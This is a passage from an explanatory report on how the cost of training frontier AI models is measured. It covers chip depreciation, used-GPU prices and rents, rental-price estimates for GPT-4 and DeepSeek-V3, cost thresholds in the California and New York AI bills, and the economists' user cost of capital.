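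Other publications that reuse the numbers can easily omit these exclusions. Our World in Data's *Hardware and energy cost to train notable AI systems* (2025) republishes Epoch AI's series in 2023 dollars and describes it as "The cost of developing the AI system". The series covers only the final training run, so its figure for GPT-4 is less than half of the development cost, even when staff costs are left out of that total.

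### Why Cottier and colleagues prefer it

Despite the omissions, Cottier and colleagues recommend the amortized cost for frontier models wherever there is enough information to calculate it. It reflects the lower prices that frontier developers pay, whereas public rental prices gave costs about twice as high on average. It also separates chips, servers, networking and energy, so a reader who doubts one input can change it and see the effect. Cottier and colleagues consider their estimates of full development cost more complete, but want more data on staff and experiments before making that the standard method.

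In the SemiAnalysis article *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, Patel and Wong (2023) question whether the cost of a run matters much. They argue that tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars of computing time is a trivial expense for companies such as Google, Meta and OpenAI with Microsoft, and that the real limit is building a cluster large enough to finish a run soon enough for researchers to learn from it and change the model's design.

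## How fast accelerators lose value

The amortized cost of a run depends on how much value its chips lose during the run. Nobody can observe that loss directly, because frontier developers rarely sell their clusters and so there is no sale price at the start or end of a run. Analysts infer the rate of loss from how fast new chips improve, from the depreciation schedules in companies' accounts, or from what old chips sell and rent for.

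These kinds of evidence measure different things. Economic depreciation is the fall in an asset's market value, while an accounting useful life is the number of years over which a company writes the asset off in its books. Managers can change a useful life in a single filing without changing the chips' market value.

### The price-performance trend

Cottier and colleagues use a depreciation rate of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, so a chip loses about 28 percent of its remaining value each year. It keeps about 52 percent of its original value after two years, 38 percent after three and 20 percent after five. Their 90 percent interval for the yearly loss runs from 21 to 34 percent.

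The rate describes arithmetic on 32-bit numbers. Newer chips also gain speed by working with shorter numbers. Cottier and colleagues note that these one-time gains would raise the rate, but they did not estimate by how much. Epoch AI's later figure for price-performance, which has it growing 1.49-fold a year since 2023, implies that a chip loses 33 percent of its value each year.

The trend measures what it would cost to replace a chip's computation. The accounting scholar Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, calls this replacement value and distinguishes it from exit value, which is what a buyer would pay for the used chip. The amortization formula assumes that the two values are equal. That is reasonable if anyone can buy a new chip at its usual price and an old chip costs no more to run than a new one for the same work.

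### Accounting useful lives

Large technology companies write off much of their AI equipment over five or six years, according to Mint's *Big Tech accounting creates a blind spot in the AI boom*. They generally use the straight-line method, which charges the same amount every year. That is 20 percent of the purchase price a year over five years, or 16.7 percent over six.

Both charges are well below the 28 percent first-year loss that the price-performance trend implies. After two years, a chip on a six-year schedule has a book value of 67 percent of its price, while the trend implies 52 percent. The gap then narrows, and after about four years and eight months the book value falls below the value implied by the trend.

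Meta and Amazon changed their depreciation schedules in opposite directions in January 2025. Meta lengthened the useful life of most of its servers and network equipment to 5.5 years. *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next* (Feeley, 2026), citing Meta's annual filing, reports that the change cut Meta's 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion and added $2.59 billion to its net income. The added income was about 4 percent of the $60.5 billion Meta earned that year. Amazon shortened the life of part of its fleet from six years to five, according to IntuitionLabs, which cites Amazon's filing for 2024. That raises the yearly depreciation charge on new equipment by a fifth.

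These lives are a loose guide to accelerators because they cover servers and network equipment generally. American accounting rules also let book value differ from market value. A company must write equipment down only when the cash it expects from using and selling it falls below book value, and it usually tests assets in groups. Rajgopal notes that the test does not discount future cash. A chip could lose half its resale value without being written down, as long as the expected cash still covers its book value.

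### The dispute over cloud companies' schedules

In late 2025 Michael Burry, the investor known from *The Big Short*, accused the large cloud companies of understating depreciation by overstating how long their chips last. He called the practice fraud, according to World Journal's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升*. Rajgopal cites his estimate that the largest companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028.

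Burry's total comes to $59 billion a year. Cutting a six-year life to three doubles the yearly charge, so an increase of that size corresponds to about $350 billion of equipment. The four largest buyers' capital spending was roughly $380 billion in 2025 alone, according to the investor newsletter article *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026). Some of that went on buildings, but Burry's total is plausible if chips are worth little after three years.

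Critics argue that chips earn most of their money early, before better ones arrive. The blog post *Mind The GAAP Again* (2026) compares them with Bitcoin mining machines, whose owners also used five-year straight-line depreciation schedules. The value of the Bitcoin a machine would still produce fell much faster than the machine's book value, and the blogger expects the same mismatch for AI hardware.

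The companies reply that old chips remain useful. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2026 that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. A month earlier, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had said that even an H100 was worth more than it had been the year before, because computing capacity was still scarce. He also expected Meta to keep using its GPUs after writing them off completely.

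Both men run companies whose reported profits depend on the answer. Rajgopal also points out that a chip can still work even if the accounting is wrong or the investment doesn't earn enough to justify its cost. Outsiders have trouble checking because Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle do not show depreciation as a separate line on their income statements. Mint reports that a new American standard will require companies to disclose it separately, but most won't have to until 2028.

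Zeoli thinks six years is a fair life for an accelerator, but that spreading its cost evenly over those years is a mistake. His example is an H100 bought in the second half of 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server, network and storage, and rented out 70 percent of the time. After running costs, it earned $32,500 in its first year, $17,800 in its second and $14,700 in its third. He assumes it will earn about $12,000 in each of the next three years. Straight-line depreciation is $6,667 every year, which makes the chip look very profitable at first and much less so at the end.

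Zeoli calculates that straight-line depreciation would take 40 percent of net cash in a fleet of constant size, where old and new chips balance out. In a fleet growing by 75 percent a year it takes only 29 percent, because most of the chips are in their best-earning years. On this account, rapid growth in spending makes cloud profits look better than they should, even if every chip lasts the full six years.

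Zeoli's figures also give a rough rate of economic depreciation. The cash that the H100 has yet to earn falls by 32 percent in the first year, from $101,000 to $68,500, and then by 26 and 29 percent in the next two years. Those rates are close to the price-performance trend, though they depend on his guess about rents up to 2029.

Lenders plan on shorter accelerator lives than companies use in their accounts. Loans secured on GPUs typically run for three to five years, according to Zeoli, and Anthropic's TPU lease runs for five.

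### Prices of used chips

The best evidence on resale comes from *DumpsterCluster*, for which Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) bought old GPUs to build a working cluster and collected second-hand prices up to March 2026. The April figures for the A100 come from *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026), by the reseller Standard Mobile Company. The yearly losses below are averages calculated from the two prices in each row, using midpoints where a source gives a range.

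| Chip | Price when new | Used price in 2026 | Average loss per year | Source of used price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | $10,000 (2018) | $60 | 48% | Cao and colleagues |
| A100 (40 GB) | $12,000 (2020) | $1,900 | 27% | Cao and colleagues |
| A100 | $10,000–15,000 (2023) | $2,800–4,500 | about 35% | Standard Mobile Company |
| H100 | $34,000 (2022) | $18,500 | 16% | Cao and colleagues |

The A100 figures are less certain than they appear in the table. Cao and colleagues use a price of $5,800 for a used A100 elsewhere in the same paper, perhaps for the 80 GB version. At that price, the chip would have lost only about 12 percent of its value a year.

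Running costs help explain why the V100 lost value so much faster than the trend, which would have left it worth about $800. An owner earns the rent minus the cost of power and space, and when the rent falls, that margin falls by a larger percentage. Zeoli estimates that an A100 costs about $0.40 an hour to run. If its rent fell by 18 percent, from $1.30 to $1.07, the margin would fall by 26 percent, from $0.90 to $0.67. Eventually the rent only covers the running cost, and the chip is worth almost nothing even though it still works. This fits Cao and colleagues' finding that GPUs lose value at an increasing rate as they age.

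Used prices provide little evidence of how much value chips lose at the ages when frontier developers train on them. GPT-4's A100s, for example, were less than two years old when its training began. Few chips of a generation are sold in bulk while large companies still use it, so the data begin three or four years after release. Cao and colleagues fit a curve to A100 prices that implies the chip keeps 92 percent of its value after three years, but they have no data for those years.

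### Rental rates since 2020

Rental prices are available for chips of every age, but they measure a chip's income rather than its value. A chip can lose value while its rent stays flat, because fewer years of rent remain.

Amazon's cloud business first rented out the A100 at $4.10 an hour in 2020. By September 2026 the A100 rented for $1.02 to $1.58, which Zeoli calculates as a fall of 18 percent a year. The H100's rental price has changed less steadily. The table combines Zeoli's figures with contract prices from SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* and the May peak from LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows*.

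| Date | H100 rent per hour | Type of price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | more than $8 | market rate | Zeoli |
| Mid-2024 | $4.77 | spot | Zeoli |
| Early 2025 | $3.60 | spot | Zeoli |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | one-year contract | SemiAnalysis |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | one-year contract | SemiAnalysis |
| 25 May 2026 | $2.94 | Ornn index | LeoDex |
| 14 September 2026 | $2.75 | spot | Zeoli |

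From the first row to the last, the rent fell by about 28 percent a year on average, the same as the price-performance trend. The match is partly luck, because the series began during one shortage and ended during another. An estimate made in October 2025 would have given a much steeper annual fall.

Old chips became more expensive to rent during 2026, though reports of the same data, which come from Ornn through the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, differ on how much. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives rises since January of 54 percent for the H100 and 9 percent for the A100. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives 35 percent for the H100, and describes 9 percent as the smallest margin by which any chip's rent exceeded the level implied by a six-year straight-line decline. Both report that the six-year-old A100 rents for more than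 it did at the start of the year.

Posted prices can differ greatly from what customers pay. According to Centrum.cz's *Chcete pořádně vydělat?* (2026), CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, listed the H100 at about $6.16 an hour in September 2026, more than twice the spot rate.

### New releases and shortages

The amortization formula smooths out a decline in value that happens in jumps. Nvidia releases a new generation roughly every two years. If the whole trend came from those releases, each one would multiply price-performance by 10^0.28, or 1.9. Until the day of a release, an existing chip would still be the best purchase and would hold its value. The next day a buyer could get 1.9 times as much computation for the same money, so the old chip's price would have to fall by 48 percent to compete.

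GPT-4 shows how much the timing of depreciation could matter. Nvidia released the H100 in September 2022, a month after OpenAI finished training GPT-4 on A100s. If accelerators lost value only when a new generation was released, the A100s would have lost none before or during the run, and the run's amortized hardware cost would be zero.

The price of a new A100 fell by only a sixth between 2020 and 2022, which fits this pattern better than the smooth curve. The formula for the smooth curve implies a fall of 43 percent by the time GPT-4's training began. A used A100 would have sold for less than a new one, so the formula's error is probably smaller than this comparison suggests. The jumps are also less abrupt in practice, because new chips take months to reach customers and buyers hold back when they expect a release. The smooth curve works for trends across many models, but it can be badly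 wrong for a single run.

A new chip lowers the price of older ones only if buyers can get it. Before late 2025, most people in the market expected H100 rents to drop as Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, arrived, according to SemiAnalysis. Instead, demand for running models grew faster than supply. Memory prices rose sharply, server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new clusters. By March 2026, customers had booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. AI companies renewed their H100 leases, some at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier, which kept those chips off the market.

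SemiAnalysis sells rental data and helps arrange rentals, so it benefits from interest in this market. But World Journal reports that Silicon Data's separate index also shows the H100's rental price rising in 2026, from just under $2 in January to nearly $3 by August. Purchase prices rose too. *Доходность выше, чем у Bitcoin* (MPAK, 2026) reports that Blackwell B200 chips were selling in September for more than at their launch a year earlier.

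Shortages can be local. In June 2026, after a crackdown on smuggling, five-year-old A100 servers tripled in price on China's black market to as much as $82,000, according to *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026).

Chinese rental quotes are also some evidence of how long sellers expect the shortage to last. In October one provider asked 84,000 yuan a month for an H100 server on a five-year lease, while a one-year lease elsewhere cost 87,000, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates*. If sellers expected rents to fall by 28 percent a year, the five-year price should have been about 42 percent lower than the one-year price, but it was 3 percent lower. However, the provider had not yet found a customer at that price, and American export controls make new chips harder to get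 in China than elsewhere.

### Wear and failure

Cottier and colleagues leave wear out of their formula, citing the failure rate of BLOOM's cluster, but that rate supports the choice only if Nvidia repairs or replaces most of the chips that fail. Two failures a week would remove 27 percent of the chips in a year if each one destroyed a chip, which is as large as the yearly loss in value from better hardware.

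Later data support them. Zeoli cites records from Delta, an American research cluster, where technicians replaced 0.36 percent of A100s and 0.82 percent of H100s a year. He also explains the often-repeated figure of about 9 percent a year, which is based on Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. Faulty GPUs and memory stopped that job 220 times in 54 days, equivalent to about 9 percent of the chips a year, but most of the faults needed only a restart, so few chips had to be replaced.

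Claims that data center GPUs last one to three years go back to an anonymous Google architect. BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* quotes the architect, but it also cites Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, who said that seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were still running at full use. Vahdat is the better source because he is a named executive describing his own company's machines. At the Delta rates, failures would add less than one percentage point to a yearly loss in value of 28 percent.

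### One run at three rates

Suppose a developer buys a cluster like GPT-4's for $800 million and starts a 100-day run the day it is ready. The cluster has lost no value before the run, so the choice of depreciation rate has its full effect on the run's amortized cost.

| Basis for the rate | Loss per year | Loss in 100 days | Hardware cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-year accounting life | 16.7% of purchase price | 4.6% | $37 million |
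| A100 rents, 2020–2026 | 18% | 5.3% | $42 million |
| Price-performance trend | 28% | 8.5% | $68 million |

The highest figure is a little less than twice the lowest. The V100's average loss of 48 percent a year would raise the cost to $131 million, but that rate reflects the end of a chip's life more than its first few months. For a run on new hardware, $40 million to $70 million is more reasonable, excluding electricity.

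In a shortage like that of 2026, the same method can give a negative cost. If the cluster gained 10 percent in value during the run, its amortized hardware cost would be minus $80 million. The developer would still have given up the income it could have earned by renting the chips to someone else for those 100 days.

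## The cloud rental price

The cloud rental price charges a run the rent that its chips could have earned. It needs no purchase price and no depreciation rate, only the size of the run and the going rate:

> Cloud rental price = price per chip-hour × chip-hours

Analysts estimate the chip-hours the same way as for the amortized cost, so both measures share any error in that estimate, which can be as large as a factor of three. The price per chip-hour is also uncertain, because the same chip rents at several prices on the same day, depending on the provider, the length of the contract and how well the customer bargains.

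### Choosing the hourly price

Cottier and colleagues collected 90 rental prices for AI chips, dated between 2015 and 2023. To price a run, they look for prices for the same chip from the developer's most likely cloud provider, which is Google Cloud for Google's own laboratories and Microsoft Azure for OpenAI. They estimate when the developer arranged its hardware by subtracting the training time and a further two months from the model's publication date, and they use the price closest to that date in the formula. If no price matches, they take one from another date or from a similar chip.

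The date rule does not work well for GPT-4, which OpenAI published in March 2023. Subtracting 95 days of training and two months of preparation gives early October 2022, about two months after the run had ended. The error probably has little effect, because the database holds few prices for each chip and those prices changed slowly in those years.

The length of the contract matters much more. Cloud providers charge less per hour for longer commitments, and Cottier and colleagues use the three-year rate, although no frontier run lasts nearly that long. They asked providers for a few custom quotes and found that negotiated prices could be far below the public list. They judged the three-year rate to be closest, on average, to what a developer would be offered, even for a shorter contract. A few quotes are weak evidence for a choice that can change the result by a factor of three. Amazon first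 charged $4.10 an hour for an A100, and at that rate GPT-4's 57 million chip-hours would have cost $234 million.

### Results for frontier models

These estimates first appeared in Stanford University's 2024 AI Index, an annual survey of the field. It estimated that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The GPT-4 estimate implies a price of $1.30 to $1.44 per A100-hour.

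Across 36 frontier models, the rental price of a training run grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, with a 90 percent interval from 2.1 to 3.1. The amortized cost grew by a factor of 2.4, which is not a statistically significant difference, but rental prices are about twice the amortized costs on average. Cottier and colleagues conclude that rental prices are good enough for measuring growth, but less reliable for estimating the cost of a single model whose developer owns its hardware or has a private deal with a cloud company.

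Gemini Ultra's rental price is more than six times its amortized cost of $30 million, while GPT-4's is about twice its amortized cost of $40 million, in line with the average. Gemini Ultra's ratio is higher because its rental price uses what Google charges cloud customers, while its amortized cost uses an estimate of what Google pays to make its chips. GPT-4 cost more by the amortized measure, but Gemini Ultra cost 2.4 times as much by rental price, which is also the ratio of the computation they used. The rental price therefore reflects the relative size of the two runs fairly well, but it is a poor guide to what Google spent.

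The actual costs of two small models, BLOOM and OPT-175B, are roughly known. The rental estimate for BLOOM was $2.0 million, two-thirds above the actual cost of about $1.2 million. For OPT-175B it was $1.5 million, a quarter below Meta's own figure of $1.98 million.

### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

The best-known training cost of recent years is a rental price. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, gave it in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it uses only some of them (about 37 billion) for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours, or 3.7 days on that cluster. DeepSeek then multiplied the chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2:

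| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The number of chip-hours DeepSeek reported is credible. At six operations per parameter per token, 37 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens require 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas to predict 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours, which is 10 percent fewer chip-hours than DeepSeek reported.

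That paper's cost estimate is $2.9 million, about half of DeepSeek's, because it uses a price of roughly $1.16 per chip-hour. Renting an H100 on the spot market cost $3.60 an hour in early 2025. At that rate DeepSeek's run would have cost $10 million, although an H800 should rent for less because Nvidia slowed the connections between chips to comply with American export rules. Estimates for the same chip-hours can therefore range from $3 million to $10 million, depending on the hourly price.

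DeepSeek stated that the figure covers only the official training of V3. It excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, in which developers change or remove one part of a design to see how much it matters. It also excludes what DeepSeek spent on its R1 series of reasoning models, although the company used one of them to help train V3 during post-training. Like any rental price, the figure also excludes salaries.

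News coverage dropped most of these conditions. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, many stories gave $5.6 million as the cost of R1, but that figure was for V3, the model R1 was built on. Others set the figure against the billions that American companies were spending on data centers, which compares the rent for one run with the purchase of hardware that will last for years.

*LLMs4All* (2025), an academic review, makes a looser comparison between V3's $5.6 million and a range of $50 million to $100 million for GPT-4. It concludes that V3 was much more cost-efficient, but doesn't explain how the GPT-4 range was calculated. If both figures are rental prices, the gap is real, but most of it comes from V3 using less computation. GPT-4's $78 million is 14 times V3's cost, and GPT-4 used about 6.5 times as much computation. V3 therefore cost about half as much per operation, which is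 unsurprising for a run two years later on newer chips. Comparing V3's cost with the $800 million price of GPT-4's cluster would make V3 seem more than 140 times cheaper, but that ratio would be meaningless because it sets a rental price against a purchase price.

Outside estimates of DeepSeek's hardware were far higher than $5.6 million. In early 2025 SemiAnalysis put the company's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion. Some commentators took this as proof that DeepSeek had lied about its costs, but the two figures are compatible. They answer different questions, as do two others that fall between them:

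| Question | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| What would the final run's chip-hours cost to rent? | $5.6 million | DeepSeek's chip-hours at $2 |
| What would all the computing for the project cost to rent? | $7–22 million | 1.2 to 4 times the final run, the range Cottier and colleagues use |
| What would the 2,048-chip cluster cost to buy? | about $140 million | The H100's price of $34,000, with server and network costs added |
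| What had the company spent on servers? | about $1.6 billion | SemiAnalysis |

The second row is the least certain, because its range comes from other companies' models and DeepSeek has not published how much computing it used for experiments. The third row could be off by a factor of two, and Chinese buyers may have paid a different price. The last row covers far more than V3, because the same servers also ran other models, research and DeepSeek's services to customers.

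Other developers' figures need the same care. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists a cost of $0.53 million for MiniMax-M1, a Chinese model. That is about $2 an hour for 512 H800s over three weeks. It covers only the reinforcement learning stage, in which the model practises tasks and learns from its successes, and excludes the larger job of training the underlying model. For several other models the guide lists chip-hours but no cost. At $2 an hour, OpenAI's gpt-oss, trained on H100s, would come to $4.2 million, and the Swiss model Apertus, trained on H200s, to about $12 million. Neither developer used the same chip as DeepSeek, so the figures would not be strictly comparable even at a uniform price.

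### When rent is the real cost

For a developer that rents its chips, the rental price is the actual cost as long as the analyst uses the contract rate and counts every hour the developer paid for. If the developer reserved a cluster, those hours include time when chips are idle, researchers are evaluating the model, or a failed job is restarting.

*Olmo 3* (2025) accounts for training cost better than most technical reports. It notes that developers usually convert chip-hours to dollars at market rates, citing DeepSeek-V3 as an example, and reports elapsed time instead. About 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the finished 32-billion-parameter model, on 1,024 H100s set aside for the project. At $2 per H100-hour, that costs $2.75 million.

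The 56 days include work that a strict count of the final run would exclude. In one stage of post-training, the researchers tried four learning rates (the setting that controls how much each step changes the model) in parallel, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the four attempts cost about $74,000, of which $18,000 went to the version they kept. Another stage needed less than a day of computing but took several days because the cluster was unstable. Each extra day on the full cluster costs $49,000, whether or not the chips are busy.

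The largest developers rent so much hardware that the hourly price is a poor measure of what they commit to spend. *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* (2025), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, estimates that a cloud company needs a five-year contract to recover the cost of its servers. For a one-gigawatt site, that contract would be worth $55 billion to $65 billion, including some profit. Such a site holds about 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, so a $60 billion contract works out to about $3.40 per chip-hour. At that rate, a 90-day run that used the whole site would have a rental price of about $3 billion. The developer would still owe the other $57 billion and would need enough work for the chips to justify it.

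According to the same discussion, one gigawatt can appear in the news as $10 billion (the cost of the building and power supply, or a year's payments by the customer), $30 billion (the cost of the computing hardware), $45 billion (the cost of hardware and building together) or $60 billion (the value of the five-year contract).

The rental price is hypothetical for a developer that owns its chips. DeepSeek describes the 2,048 H800s as its own cluster, so it probably never paid the $2 an hour. If DeepSeek could have rented out the chips at that rate, the figure still measures the income it gave up by training on them. An owner could easily get that rate in a shortage, but it might have to accept a lower price if it were renting out tens of thousands of chips at once for three months.

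OpenAI trained GPT-4 on Microsoft's machines under a partnership whose prices are private. Cottier and colleagues expect such arrangements to cost less than public rates. The $78 million is therefore an estimate of what an outsider would have paid under a long contract, and OpenAI's actual payments could have been well below it.

### Dollar thresholds in law

Legislators in California and New York wrote the rental price into AI safety bills to decide which models the rules would cover. The Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most powerful models to write safety plans, commission audits and be able to shut a model down. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the bill covered a model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and the computation cost more than $100 million. Developers had to calculate that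 cost from the average market prices of cloud computing at the start of training, "as reasonably assessed by the developer". A model made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model was itself covered if the extra training used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

Lawyers at Inside Global Tech explain that the dollar threshold was meant to exclude models from small companies. Any measure of cost could have done that, but the rental price has practical advantages for a legislator. Two developers that do the same computation at the same time get the same figure, whether they own their chips or rent them, and neither can lower it by changing its accounting. A test based on amortized cost would need purchase records and an agreed rate of depreciation, and companies disagree about how long a server lasts. GPT-4's $800 million cluster would have met a test based on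 capital outlay even if the developer had used only a small part of it.

The duties under SB 1047 would also have begun before training, so a developer would have had to know in advance whether its model would be covered. It could have estimated this by multiplying the planned chip-hours by the current rental price. Cloud companies would have needed the same definition, because they would have had to identify any customer using enough computing to train a covered model.

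At first the dollar test would have made no difference, because no existing model had reached 10²⁶ operations when the law firm Foley (2024) reviewed the bill in July 2024. The largest, Gemini Ultra, had used about 5 × 10²⁵. Its rental price of $191 million was well over the dollar limit, so only the computation test excluded it. Its amortized cost was under the limit, so by that measure it would have failed both tests.

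The dollar test would have begun to matter once 10²⁶ operations cost less than $100 million. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second, so at 40 percent of that speed the computation takes about 70 million chip-hours. The cost then depends on which rent the developer picks:

| Price per H100-hour | Type of price | Cost of 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| $1.70 | one-year contract, October 2025 | $119 million |
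| $2.75 | spot, September 2026 | $193 million |
| $6.16 | CoreWeave's list price, September 2026 | $431 million |

All three are above $100 million, but the first is close, and a rent of $1.42 would bring the cost down to the threshold. Newer chips could bring it lower. The discussion on LessWrong gives a GB200 chip's speed as 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. The bill would have counted 8-bit operations the same as any others. At 40 percent of that speed and $3.40 an hour, 10²⁶ operations would cost about $47 million. They would cost about $95 million with 16-bit numbers, which run at half the speed. In both cases, a developer could pass the computation threshold without being covered by the law. It could use twice as much computation with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers before the law applied.

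This gap would have widened every year. From 2026 the $100 million threshold would have risen with California's consumer prices, while the amount of computation that a dollar buys normally grows by 38 to 49 percent a year. California's Government Operations Agency could not have corrected the gap, because the bill let it revise the computation threshold from 2027 but not the dollar threshold, according to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*. Lowering the computation threshold to 10²⁵ operations would have added only those models whose training still cost more than $100 million.

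SB 1047 would also have used cloud rental prices to set fines. For a violation that caused serious harm or an imminent risk to public safety, a developer could have been fined up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training computation at cloud prices, and up to 30 percent for later violations. The fine would have been based on those prices even if the developer had trained the model more cheaply on its own chips. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, according to LegiScan's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

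New York's legislature passed a bill with the same two thresholds in June 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, defined "compute cost" as the cost of the final training run at the average published prices of cloud computing in the United States when training began. The first Senate draft had referred only to computing used in training, at average market prices. Counting only the final run lowers the cost, because it excludes experiments and failed attempts. Using published prices probably raises it, because negotiated prices are often well below list prices. The RAISE Act did not define the final training run, so a developer could have disputed whether it included reinforcement learning after the main run.

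The bill also covered smaller models trained on the outputs of a covered model, a method called knowledge distillation, if their own compute cost more than $5 million. The hourly price used can decide whether a run exceeds that limit. A run the size of DeepSeek-V3's would cost $5.6 million at DeepSeek's $2 an hour, which is over the limit, but would be exempt at $1.16 an hour because it would cost $3.2 million.

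The safety duties applied only to a "large developer", one that had trained a covered model and spent more than $100 million in total on training such models. Any company that had trained an ordinary covered model already met the spending condition, since each of these models cost more than $100 million. The condition mattered only for a company whose covered models were all distilled, which could have trained nearly twenty at just over $5 million each before the duties applied.

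### What replaced the cost test

Both states later stopped using the price of a training run as a criterion and used the developer's revenue instead. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed a year to the day after his veto, keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, legislators added a revenue threshold, at first $100 million a year, to avoid overburdening smaller startups. In the later version that the Assembly analyzed, the main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Developers that meet only the computation threshold must publish a simpler transparency report.

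New York followed. Governor Kathy Hochul approved the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and an amending bill in the State Senate replaced the original text. The new version has no threshold for training cost. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, explicitly including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

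Revenue is easier to check than a hypothetical rent, because companies already report it to their investors or tax authorities and nobody has to choose a price. But under a revenue test, a new company with rich investors and no customers could spend $500 million on a training run and avoid the main duties, which would have applied under the cost test. The revenue test also covers a large company whose run of 10²⁶ operations cost only $50 million, which the cost test would have exempted. Legislators who want to spare startups may prefer the revenue test, but it is a weaker measure of how much a developer has invested in a particular model.

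Recent federal proposals set thresholds for everything a company spends on developing AI, which avoids the problem of pricing one run. The FRONTIER Act, which Rep. Trahan's office (2026) summarized in July, sets thresholds for computation, revenue and spending, and would allow a new official in the Department of Commerce to raise them. PolicyRisk describes H.R. 9925, a House bill with similar thresholds, as covering developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations if the developers had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development during the previous 36 months. The proposals leave open how to count spending on chips. A company that buys a $1 billion cluster would meet the spending threshold at once if the full purchase price counted, but might take several years to reach it if only depreciation did.

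## Converting one measure into another

Anyone who can buy a chip can also rent it out, so a chip's price and its rent normally move together. Economists worked out this relationship for machines in general in the 1960s. They call the cost of having a machine available for a year, whether rented or owned, the user cost of capital. The formula for it connects the three measures of what a training run costs.

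### The user cost of capital

Suppose an investor has $40,000 and a bank pays 10 percent interest, or $4,000 a year. The investor could instead buy an accelerator, rent it out for a year and then sell it. If the chip loses 28 percent of its value, it sells for $28,800, a loss of $11,200. Buying the chip is then as good as the bank only if the rent, after electricity and other running costs, comes to $15,200. At a lower rent nobody would buy chips to rent out, and at a higher rent more people would, until competition brought the rent down. *The Hall-Jorgenson Model of Investment*, an online explanation of work by the economists Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson, derives the formula from this choice:

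> Fair rent per year = price × (interest rate + yearly rate of value loss) + running costs

Jorgenson (1967), in *The Theory of Investment Behavior*, gives the rent as c = q(r + δ) − q̇, where q is the price of the machine, r is the interest rate, δ is the share of the machine that wears out each year, and q̇ is the yearly change in the machine's price. Few accelerators wear out, but their prices fall, so q̇ is negative and subtracting it raises the rent. The version above combines wear and falling prices into a single rate of value loss.

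According to Jorgenson, a firm that owns its machines should charge itself the market rent when it decides how to use them. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) applies this idea to unfinished data centers. It values each hour an H100 sits idle during construction at $2.40, the spot rent, because an owner who could not earn that much from using a chip would do better to rent it out.

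*User Cost*, an encyclopedia entry, notes that most kinds of machine have no active rental market, so economists have to calculate the rent from the formula. AI chips do have such a market, so the formula can be checked against actual rents. Diewert shows in *Issues in the Measurement of Capital Services, Depreciation, Asset Price Changes* that, under certain assumptions, anyone who knows the prices, rents or depreciation rates of machines of each age can calculate the other two.

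The capital outlay is the price in this formula, before any yearly rate applies. The amortized cost is that price times the rate of value loss, plus electricity. It excludes interest. The cloud rental price includes interest and also has to cover the building, the hours when no customer is using the chips, and the provider's profit.

Taxes also raise the rent an owner needs. *Optimal Capital Accumulation and Corporate Investment Behavior* (Jorgenson and Siebert, 1968) adds corporate tax to the formula and tests it on fifteen large American companies. If a company can deduct all its machines' loss of value, the tax falls only on its return. An investor who wants a 10 percent return after a 21 percent tax then needs 12.7 percent before tax.

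Jorgenson and Siebert also test a version that ignores changes in the price of machines. That version would not work for accelerators. With 10 percent interest and 1 percent wear a year, it implies that a $40,000 chip would rent for about $0.50 an hour plus running costs, far below what providers charge.

### One cluster at three prices

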